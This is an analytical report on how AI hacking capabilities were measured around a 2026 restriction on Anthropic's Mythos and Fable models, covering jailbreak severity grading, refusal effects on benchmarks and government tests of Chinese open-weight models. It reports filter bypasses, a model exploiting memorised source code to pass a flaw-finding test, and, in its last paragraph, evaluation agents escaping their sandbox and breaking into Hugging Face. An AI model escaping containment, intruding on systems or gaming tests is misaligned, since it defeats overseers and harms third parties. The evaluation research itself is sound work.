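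The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to discover Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have scored high. The same output would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. Changing the baseline this way makes sense for a single known flaw, but for abilities in general it brings back the difficulty with gpt-oss, where many small additions to what is available can each look harmless.

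Under the draft, a technique can be severe if it substantially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The draft also lowers the score when many outputs are wrong and an expert has to sort them. A reproduction test that records only whether another model can produce an output misses both factors. To measure capability gain properly, Anthropic would have had to report how often each model succeeded, what resources it needed, and how many false alarms it produced.

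Anthropic applies the same idea to Fable 5's filters. They are supposed to block "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, which means finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Searching for flaws that other models can find counts as low-risk, although the filters still block much of it as a precaution. What Fable 5 should refuse therefore depends on what Kimi and GPT can do, so Anthropic has to keep testing rival models to know which searches count as high-uplift.

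*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process for such reports. They would reproduce the reported bypass and variants of it, test the bypass on models from across the industry, and match the response to the severity. Testing variants would help with the small sample, and having the government run the tests would remove the developer's conflict of interest. One of CNAS's four measures of severity, "unlocks", is much the same as capability gain. It ranges from abilities that people already have to severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach.

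By November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest American AI developers, had taken up the idea. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Forum proposed a rating system modeled on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. Capability gain is still one of the criteria, along with the scope of a bypass and how easy it is to deploy.

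### How refusals lower a restricted model's score

The reproduction test avoided a problem with ordinary benchmarks of models like Fable 5. Fable 5's filters screen every request and are strictest in the subjects that led to the restriction, so an outside tester who asks a hard question about biology or hacking may get no answer, or an answer from a different model.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports the results of independent tests of Fable 5 in June. In Anthropic's apps, blocked requests went automatically to Opus 4.8. Developers who connected to the model directly got a refusal unless they had turned on the same fallback. In tests by the company Vals AI, Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56 percent and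 dropped from second place to 94th.

The two figures differ by 37.62 points, the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so neither measures Fable 5's knowledge of science. Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.62 percent of the test, and Opus 4.8 gave about 40 percent of the correct answers in the higher score. If Opus 4.8 was right on 90 percent of the questions passed to it, Fable 5 refused about 42 percent of the test and got about 95 percent of the rest right. The 95 percent is close to the 94 percent in Anthropic's own results, which thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

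Treating refusals as a lack of ability can easily produce a false match. V4 Pro scored 90 percent on GPQA Diamond in CAISI's tests. Fable 5's 55.56 percent shows only that it would not answer, but comparing the two scores makes V4 Pro look far better at science than Anthropic's best public model.

The error is likely to be worse in hacking, where Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly everything. Suppose Mythos 5 can solve 80 of 100 hacking tasks, while Opus 4.8 and a Chinese model can each solve 45. If Fable 5 refuses all 100 and refusals count as failures, it scores zero and the Chinese model appears to be far ahead. With the fallback to Opus 4.8 turned on, Fable 5 scores 45 and the two appear to be level. Neither result shows the 35-task gap between Mythos 5 and the Chinese model.

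On ProgramBench, a programming test, Fable 5 handed every task to Opus 4.8, so its score with the fallback would be Opus 4.8's. Anthropic's figures, as listed by thezvi, are 79 to 88 percent for Opus 4.8 and 84 to 93 percent for Mythos 5, so a tester would have missed Mythos 5's lead of about five points.

Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index only slightly, from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. An official who looked at that index alone would have no reason to suspect that the science score had collapsed.

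| How the tester treats refused tasks | What the score measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | What a user gets without a fallback | A weaker foreign model that answers everything looks equal or better |
| Let another model answer | What a user gets from the two models together | A foreign model that equals the fallback looks equal to the restricted model |
| Leave them out | The restricted model on the tasks its filters allow | The tasks most relevant to the restriction disappear |

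Testers on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, tried leaving out refused tasks. Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks. It passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it completed alone, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8 and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8. This compares the models fairly on permitted work, but it can't show whether Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 are also close on the work the filters block.

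Refusals can be hard to spot. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search for it. The biology software company LatchBio found that a later version, Fable 5.1, often refused partway through a task, typically after running four commands. A tester who checks only the final result could mistake the refusal for inability.

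The filters also change. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Fable 5 scored 54.8 percent on the company's software engineering test after its return in July, about 10 points lower than in June. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, which flags more harmless programming requests. A foreign model with a score of 55 would have trailed Fable 5 by about 10 points in June and matched it in July without any change in its ability.

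As a safeguard, Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts for 30 days so that it could investigate bypasses. The ARC Prize Foundation would not let Anthropic keep its private puzzles, so it declined to run its verified evaluation, which would have been a held-out test.

A score that includes refusals is still useful to a buyer choosing between Fable 5 and a Chinese model. But the June order was about a bypass, so the relevant comparison was with Mythos 5, which only Anthropic, its selected partners and government testers could use. Outsiders could test Kimi K2.7 but could not run the same tasks on Mythos 5.

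## GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 against Claude Mythos, 2026: claims of parity and government tests

In June 2026, while Anthropic's newest models were under export control, news reports said that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model anyone could download, had caught up with Claude Mythos at finding software flaws. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on June 16. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report in which security researchers called the model "on par" with Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios, though still behind American models in other areas. Sivesind (2026) wrote in *Alert* that a Beijing laboratory had done exactly what US export controls were meant to prevent.

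Critics of the controls quickly took up the argument. Saif Khan, who worked on export restrictions in the Biden administration, said that banning Fable 5 while selling China the chips to develop its own version was "a gift to China".

Over the next few weeks, British and American government testers found GLM-5.2, and then the stronger Kimi K3, well behind the best American models at hacking. The news reports and the government tests could both be right because they measured different things.

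### What Semgrep compared

Much of the evidence for the June reports came from the security company Semgrep. Its *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) describes a test on one kind of flaw, the insecure direct object reference. A website with this flaw looks up a record by the number in a request without checking whether the user is allowed to see it, so a user can get someone else's data by changing the number.

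Semgrep had models search real open-source programs for these flaws. It scored them by F1, which combines precision (P), the share of reported flaws that are real, with recall (R), the share of real flaws that the model finds. The formula is 2PR/(P + R), so a model must do reasonably well on both to score well.

| Model | Scaffold | F1 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Semgrep's own | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Semgrep's own | 53 |
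| GLM-5.2 | A simple one, with only a prompt | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8/4.7 | Claude Code | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | Probably OpenAI's Codex | 20 |

Semgrep named Mythos in its title but reported no results for it. GLM-5.2 beat Claude models that ran in a different scaffold, leading the best of them by two points. Semgrep's own scaffold, which lists the places where a program accepts requests and points the model to them, made a much bigger difference. It tripled GPT-5.5's score and nearly doubled that of Opus 4.8. Semgrep did not report a result for GLM-5.2 in that scaffold.

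Semgrep warned that this was "one task, one dataset, one run". Its *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* reports a later run in which GLM-5.2 scored 26.8 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 23.6 percent. GLM-5.2's score had fallen 12 points, slightly more than its original lead over Opus 4.8.

For *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026), Semgrep scanned its most difficult program, which had 27 known flaws, five times with each model. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 each found about four flaws (14 percent) per scan, and 19 of the 27 were not found by any model. The models found a textbook flaw in code for downloading files but missed the same mistake in code for listing documents. They performed similarly on this program mainly because they all found the easy flaws and missed the hard ones.

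Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites a second test, by the company Graphistry, as showing GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at cybersecurity investigation. GLM-5.2 solved 28 of the 59 tasks, according to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*.

The Journal's researchers found that both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 could match Mythos at finding bugs with additional prompting. ChinaTechNews gives no tasks or scores for this comparison. If the finding is right, an ordinary American product could match Mythos in those cases too.

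### AISLE's test of small models

The argument that cheap models could do what Mythos did predates GLM-5.2. In April 2026 the security company AISLE tested small and open-weight models on flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview at its release. The test shows how much a comparison depends on the code the models are given, though it included neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3.

Fort explains in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that AISLE gave each model the flawed function and a description of its context, then asked it to look for security problems. The models had no tools and did not have to search the rest of the program. All eight, including OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b, found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. They did much worse on a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD. Only gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole problem, and one model called the code secure.

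A reader then gave gpt-oss-20b the corrected FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE repeated this check with more models, and only gpt-oss-120b recognized the corrected code as safe in all three runs. Three other models reported a flaw every time. If a model reports a flaw in both versions, its correct report on the flawed version is not evidence that it can tell them apart.

Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search, but he argues that a well-designed scaffold can narrow the search for them. AISLE builds such systems, so it has an interest in that conclusion. AISLE's *System Over Model* provides some evidence for it, reporting that a simple scanner working through entire codebases repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw with very small models. In a LessWrong discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*,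 Fort called the tests on isolated code "toy experiments" and pointed instead to the flaws that AISLE's full system had found in widely used software.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it could both find flaws and turn them into working attacks (exploit development). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence for each ability. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

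Epoch AI could not tell how big the advance in finding software flaws was, because no benchmark of that skill was still hard enough to separate the best models. Organizations with access to Mythos Preview reported far more serious flaws in April and May 2026 than before, but they may also have spent much more on searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI scanners had already checked.

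GLM-5.2 could match Mythos at finding some kinds of flaw and still be far behind in exploit development, where the evidence for Mythos's lead is strongest.

Some early comparisons also used a weaker version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that an early internal version was close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, while the version that Anthropic gave to selected organizations was much better. A claim that a model "matches Mythos Preview" could refer to either version.

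### The government tests

CAISI used a public benchmark, ExploitBench, to measure GLM-5.2's exploit development in July 2026. Lee and Brumley (2026) built the benchmark from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the flawed program and the change that fixed it, then builds the most powerful attack it can. It gets credit for up to 16 milestones, starting with running the faulty code and crashing the program. The last is arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run any code the attacker chooses.

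| Test, score in percent | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21 | 38 | 41 | 57 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39 | 48 | 71 | 66 |

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had not published any hacking scores for the model, so the claims of parity did not come from the developer's benchmark results.

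Britain's AISI used two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill, with five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On these, GLM-5.2 again performed about as well as Opus 4.6. The second was The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, with ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. In this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking. In its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

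The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, a week after Moonshot released it. The table combines the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with chart figures reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
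| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | No figure | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the most capable |

The ExploitBench percentages make Kimi K3 look closer to a working attack than it was. Five of the 16 milestones involve only reaching and triggering the flaw. A model that did this for every flaw and got no further would score 5/16, or 31 percent, almost the same as Kimi K3. The count of complete exploits is more useful to an official worried about attacks.

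Scores from the two government assessments are also hard to compare. Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier assessment, while the leading US models averaged 76 percent in the joint one. The joint assessment may have used stronger models, a different setup or both.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, found a similar pattern. In its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), GLM-5.2 solved difficult individual tasks but completed none of the multi-stage attacks in the CyScenarioBench suite. It also solved none of the open-ended research problems on real targets in the FrontierCyber suite. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model the company had seen complete a CyScenarioBench attack, but that it solved nothing on FrontierCyber.

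Epoch AI lists Anthropic's figures for CyScenarioBench as 16.6 percent for Opus 4.8, 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 36.7 percent for Mythos 5. Irregular's result shows that Kimi K3 can finish such an attack, but Irregular gives no success rate for it.

### What small samples allow

Kimi K3 wrote no complete exploits for the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, but its true success rate on flaws like these could still be as high as about 7 percent. A model with a success rate of r would fail on all 41 with probability (1 − r)^41, which falls to 5 percent when r is about 7 percent. The American models averaged 20 out of 41, or 49 percent, and chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. However, every flaw came from one program, so the gap could be different for operating systems or company websites.

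The network results are less precise. Completing one of ten runs is compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, and completing six of ten with a rate from 26 to 88 percent. If two equally good models completed seven of 20 runs between them, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as one and six about 6 percent of the time. The average step reached is better evidence of a gap because it uses partial progress from every run.

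A small test can reveal a large gap but can't establish a close match. If another model had also solved 28 of Graphistry's 59 tasks, the true difference between it and GLM-5.2 could still be about 18 percentage points in either direction. If two models each solve half of all tasks, an evaluator would need roughly 1,200 tasks per model to have an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that the foreign one is no more than 5 points worse. None of the tests behind the June claims was described as nearly that large.

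### Why long attacks show a longer lag

GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's narrow tasks and almost seven on the network attack. One likely reason is that small differences in reliability multiply over a long attack. If an attack has 32 equally difficult steps and a single failure ends it, a model that succeeds at each step with probability p finishes with probability p^32. A model that succeeds at 99 percent of single steps would finish 72 percent of its attempts, while a model that scores four points lower on single steps, at 95 percent, would finish only 19 percent.

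Kimi K3 completed one run in ten, which by the same formula implies a success rate of about 93 percent per step. A model that finishes 65 percent of its runs would need almost 99 percent. These figures are rough because the steps in The Last Ones vary in difficulty. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge.

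AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because they could not keep a long task on track. Irregular's results point towards the second explanation. Irregular found GLM-5.2 about as sophisticated as Opus 4.6 on limited tasks but less reliable, and the main gap was in carrying out long chains of dependent steps.

American models showed the same weakness earlier. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that GPT-5.2-Codex did well on individual tasks but completed none of the CyScenarioBench attacks. According to Irregular, closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later.

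Narrow tasks also become too easy for the best models. UK AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its narrow set, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The set can therefore show that GLM-5.2 performs like Opus 4.6, but not the full gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos.

Which lag matters depends on whom the restriction is meant to stop. A professional team can plan an attack itself and use a model for individual problems, so the four-month lag on narrow tasks is more relevant. The longer lag is more relevant to someone with little skill, or to a criminal group that wants to attack hundreds of networks without much staff, because they need a model that can carry out the whole attack alone. However, the evidence for the longer lag is weaker, and it comes from simulated networks with no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there could still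 fail against a well-defended company.

To judge whether the restriction on Mythos still works, officials should look first at exploit development and then at long attacks, because those are the areas where Mythos clearly surpassed earlier models. If a foreign model matches Mythos on one kind of bug-finding, that is not enough to show that the restriction has stopped working.

### How budgets change the result

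In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, success rates rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which many attackers could afford. AISI warned that a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million.

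The effect is even larger when tasks are measured by how long they would take a skilled person. AISI estimated that the best models could complete tasks of about two hours with 80 percent reliability when given 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of 14 hours when given 50 million.

Even tests with those larger budgets did not show the models' full ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that all ten models tested on AISI's hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, and three of the five tested on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million. An AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, likewise found no point at which extra computing stopped helping. Extra computing helped much less on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, where nearly doubling the budget to 30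 million tokens raised scores by only 0.3 percentage points.

AISI's estimate of the lag on narrow tasks appears to hold despite this problem. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the same American models as before.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators show how scores change with the token budget and compare models at equal budgets. But institutes count tokens differently. An AI agent repeatedly rereads its earlier work, and AISI counts those tokens in full every time. CAISI's weighted total for its hacking puzzles counts output tokens in full, new input at 23 percent and total input at 2 percent.

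If a model writes 200,000 tokens and reads 1 million new ones in a run, but rereading brings its total input to 50 million, AISI would count 50.2 million tokens, while CAISI would count 200,000 + 230,000 + 1,000,000, or about 1.4 million. CAISI's limit of 1 million weighted tokens could therefore allow about as much work as an AISI limit of 35 million. An official who compared only the two limits would think CAISI had allowed its models far less work.

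The same number of tokens can also cost different amounts with different models. At advertised prices, a full run of The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6, so an attacker could give GLM-5.2 almost twice as many tokens for the same money. If success rises steadily with each doubling of tokens, this would improve GLM-5.2's results only a little.

### Scaffolds and repeated attempts

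Lee and Brumley found that a simple change to the scaffold helped one model develop exploits and hurt another. They ran each model with and without automatic reminders to submit partial work, keep going or concentrate on an achievable goal. With the reminders, the number of flaws for which GPT-5.5 reached a middle level of exploitation rose from 13 to 22. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number fell from 16 to 8, partly because more runs ended in technical failures.

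CAISI used these reminders when it tested GLM-5.2. They had made little difference to the previous version, GLM 5.1, which reached the middle level for three flaws with or without them. None of the three Chinese models that Lee and Brumley tested achieved arbitrary code execution in either condition, while Mythos Preview did so for 18 of the 41 flaws without reminders and 16 with them. A better scaffold might well narrow the gap between GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 and Mythos, but given these results, the choice of scaffold is unlikely to explain most of it.

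On an easier test, a scaffold can bring a model close to the top score. CyberGym asks models to trigger 1,507 known flaws, usually by making a program crash. Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 84.8 percent in a system that divides the work among several specialized agents. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports nearly the same score, 84.5 percent, for GLM-5.3, a later model that Z.ai trained specifically to find flaws. The older GLM-5.1 had scored 84.0 percent in Tencent's system, so upgrading the model added less than a percentage point. Epoch AI considers CyberGym close to saturated, so a high score on it is poor evidence that a model matches Mythos.

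The number of scans can change which model finds more flaws. In Semgrep's repeated scans, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 found the same number of flaws per scan, but Opus 4.8 kept finding the same ones, while GLM-5.2's findings varied. After five scans, GLM-5.2 had found 22 percent of the flaws and Opus 4.8 15 percent. An attacker who can scan repeatedly might therefore prefer GLM-5.2, although Semgrep did not measure how many false alarms the extra scans produced.

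Repeated attempts would also help Kimi K3 with network attacks. If it succeeds one time in ten, an attacker needs 22 independent attempts for a 90 percent chance of at least one success, compared with three for a model that succeeds 65 percent of the time. The extra attempts only cost money in a simulation without defenders, but against a real company, each failure could alert the security staff and make the next attempt harder.

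### Hosting limits and safeguards

UK AISI and CAISI ran only a few tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. Their overall estimate of its hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone and uses the same kind of item response scoring as CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation. The estimates for other models draw on more kinds of task, so the Kimi K3 estimate has a wider margin of error and depends heavily on one skill.

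CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran a compressed version, which appears to be the one Z.ai offers its customers. As with V4 Pro, CAISI checked its setup by reproducing the developer's scores, in this case on a science test and a mathematics competition. Any small errors from compression would have more chances to accumulate in a hacking task with hundreds of steps than in either of these.

In both assessments, the American models ran with system-level safeguards such as filters turned off, which suits a comparison with Mythos. Finding out whether criminals would do better with Kimi K3 than with a filtered American product would require another test with the safeguards on.

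CAISI left every model's refusal training in place. That probably did little to lower GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score, because in a separate check the model refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, although it refused most openly malicious requests. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss further to find its limits, but the two institutes do not report doing this with the Chinese models.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models. But the tests probably also underestimated the best American models, because many were still improving when they ran out of tokens. Better elicitation of both groups could therefore either shorten or lengthen the lag.

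### How long a match with Mythos might take

AISI's figure of four to seven months is GLM-5.2's lag behind American models that were older and weaker than Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, and open-weight models stay four to seven months behind that trend, they would match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its April 2026 release, between March and June 2027. With Epoch AI's wide confidence interval, the range becomes November 2026 to December 2027. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

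The restriction itself may affect when Chinese models catch up. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable 5. The Decoder suggests that such training could explain why Kimi K3 is stronger on general tests than at hacking. Fable 5's filters block advanced hacking requests, so its outputs would contain few examples of those skills for another model to learn from. The test results fit this explanation, but they would also fit if Moonshot had put less effort into hacking. If The Decoder is right, lifting the restriction because Chinese models seem close would give their developers the examples they lack.

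## GLM-5.3, August 2026: judging a foreign model that outsiders cannot test

Government testers judged GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 after their developers had published the weights. On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a successor to GLM-5.2, and said it came close to Claude Mythos 5 at identifying software flaws. But Axios reported that Z.ai was holding back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The company planned to use that time to finish its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards.

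Baptista and Chen, who covered the announcement for Reuters, give the scores Z.ai reported for both models.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

The claim of near-parity rested on CyberGym. GLM-5.3 led by about ten of the 1,507 tasks, which could easily be chance. GLM-5.2 had already done about as well in Tencent's system, so the new score was weak evidence that GLM-5.3 had caught up.

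The other results showed a large gap in exploit development that grew with time. Mythos 5 was 76 tasks ahead after two hours and 117 ahead after six. These times may not be actual elapsed hours. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a company blog post, Z.ai later disclosed in footnotes that it had adjusted the time limit on ExploitGym, a test of attack development, for each model's writing speed. Under such a rule, a model that writes half as fast gets twice as long. This is a fair way to compare skill, but it hides differences in speed, which would matter to someone racing to attack a system before its owner repairs it.

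Z.ai's own figures were enough to reject the idea that GLM-5.3 equaled Mythos 5 at hacking in general, but not to establish whether the figures were right.

### What happened after the release

According to noze, Z.ai published the weights on August 25, three days before its own deadline. CAISI published an assessment on September 17 and called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. It put the model about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

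Anthropic's result was more alarming. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the model could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts (about 12 percent), while Mythos Preview produced 56 (about 14 percent).

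If the attempts were independent and each model had 410 of them, the true difference could range from about 6 points in Mythos Preview's favor to 3 points in GLM-5.3's. Repeated attempts at the same flaws would widen that range. An evaluator who had set a non-inferiority margin of 2 points could not have declared a match, even though the totals look almost the same. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had reason to draw attention to the dangers of a model with weak safeguards, but a match also weakens the case for restricting Mythos Preview.

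Whether GLM-5.3 "matches Mythos" depends on the version of Mythos. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April, while Z.ai had compared GLM-5.3 with the newer Mythos 5. On exploit development, the evidence fits a model close to Mythos Preview and well short of Mythos 5.

Irregular tested the released weights of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical.

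Irregular also found a new problem with bug-finding tests, described in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). The researchers had planted flaws in open-source code, which ought to prevent a model from remembering the answers. But GLM-5.3 remembered the original code, and comparing it with the altered version could reveal the flaw. Recalled code contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, although in some of them the model had already found the flaw. Real software with an unknown flaw usually has no correct version to remember, so scores from such a test can overstate what the model would do for an attacker. Irregular had seen closed models do the same thing, so correcting only GLM-5.3's score would be unfair.

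The last of these evaluations came from Japan's AI Safety Institute on October 30. It found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That agrees with Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores, which rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent.

Testers still disagreed about how far GLM-5.3 lagged. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and finds GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counted back from August, CAISI's estimate of four months gives April, when Mythos Preview appeared, while Epoch AI's gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. An official deciding whether the restriction on Mythos Preview still had any effect could reach a different answer depending on which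 estimate they used.

### Developers' scores and hosted services

Before August 25, an official would have had to judge GLM-5.3 without the weights. For a model that stays closed, that situation is permanent.

A developer's own scores can show what it is willing to claim in public, and a low score is often more informative than a high one. Z.ai had no reason to invent a 24-point deficit on ExploitBench. High scores tend to suggest a match where there is none, because the developer chooses the tests, the scaffold and the number of attempts, and can publish only its best run. The bias can go the other way if a company expects trouble for having too capable a model. For example, a Chinese developer that feared an export ban on its model might prefer to report a modest hacking score.

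Some developers publish even less. In June the Chinese security company 360 said that its flaw-finding system, Tulongfeng, had reached the level of Mythos by combining AI models with security data and automated tools. Baptista and Chen report that nobody outside the company had verified this. The claim alone is weak evidence that Tulongfeng matches Mythos.

Outsiders had a second source of evidence about GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that customers could already use the model through Z.ai's paid service, with subscriptions from $18 a month, while the weights were still private. Artificial Analysis gave it 60 points on its general index, the same as Kimi K3. It ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5, on FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult programming projects, according to the business news site KrASIA.

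These tests showed that the model was real and good at programming, but they were much less useful for judging the restricted capability. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied on the general index, while Z.ai reported ExploitBench scores of 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3 and 32.2 percent for Kimi K3. An official who relied on the index would have missed this difference, which was the most important one between the two models.

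A hacking test run through a hosted service is more likely to show a false gap than a false match. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and that only verified users would get its most sensitive security functions. A tester with an ordinary account might therefore have measured the filters rather than the model's ability. A false match is still possible because a service can add tools or computing power that the model alone doesn't have.

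The operator of a hosted service can recognize a tester's account and send its requests to a better or worse model, keep the questions for later training, or change the model the day after the test. Testers also cannot be sure whose model is answering. Z.ai had offered a smaller version of GLM-5.3 on outside platforms under the name Ox Alpha, and it became popular before the company confirmed where it came from. Testers can reduce these risks by using several ordinary accounts, repeating the test on different dates, and mixing in questions whose expected scores they already know. If the developer later publishes the weights, testers can rerun the tasks to check whether the service had been offering the same model.

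### Computing power, traces and intelligence

If nobody can use the model, analysts may try to estimate how much computation went into training it. They can get a rough total by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed the developer achieves and the length of training. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. But if analysts know only that the same chips ran for 60 to 120 days at 20 to 50 percent of full speed, their estimate ranges from about 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25.

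Such an estimate can establish roughly how large a training run a developer could carry out, but it is much less useful for judging the resulting model. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, though both versions had the same base model, the same design and 753 billion parameters. Z.ai got the improvement from further training on longer and more varied tasks, some of which rewarded the model for finding security flaws. An estimate for the base model would have been identical for both versions.

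Computing estimates therefore tend to produce a false gap when a developer has good methods, and Anthropic's figures for its own models make that possibility hard to dismiss. They can produce a false match if the analyst assumes that every developer uses chips as well as the leading laboratories do. A developer can also hide computing power by buying chips through intermediaries or renting them abroad, or exaggerate it to impress investors.

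Traces left in attacks are a different sort of evidence because they show what someone did to a real target. In July, OpenAI's evaluation agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The break-in revealed something about those agents that a simulated network could not have. Investigators can sometimes find prompts, logs or an AI service account that connect an attack to a model. More often they find only the attack code, which a person or a different model could have written.

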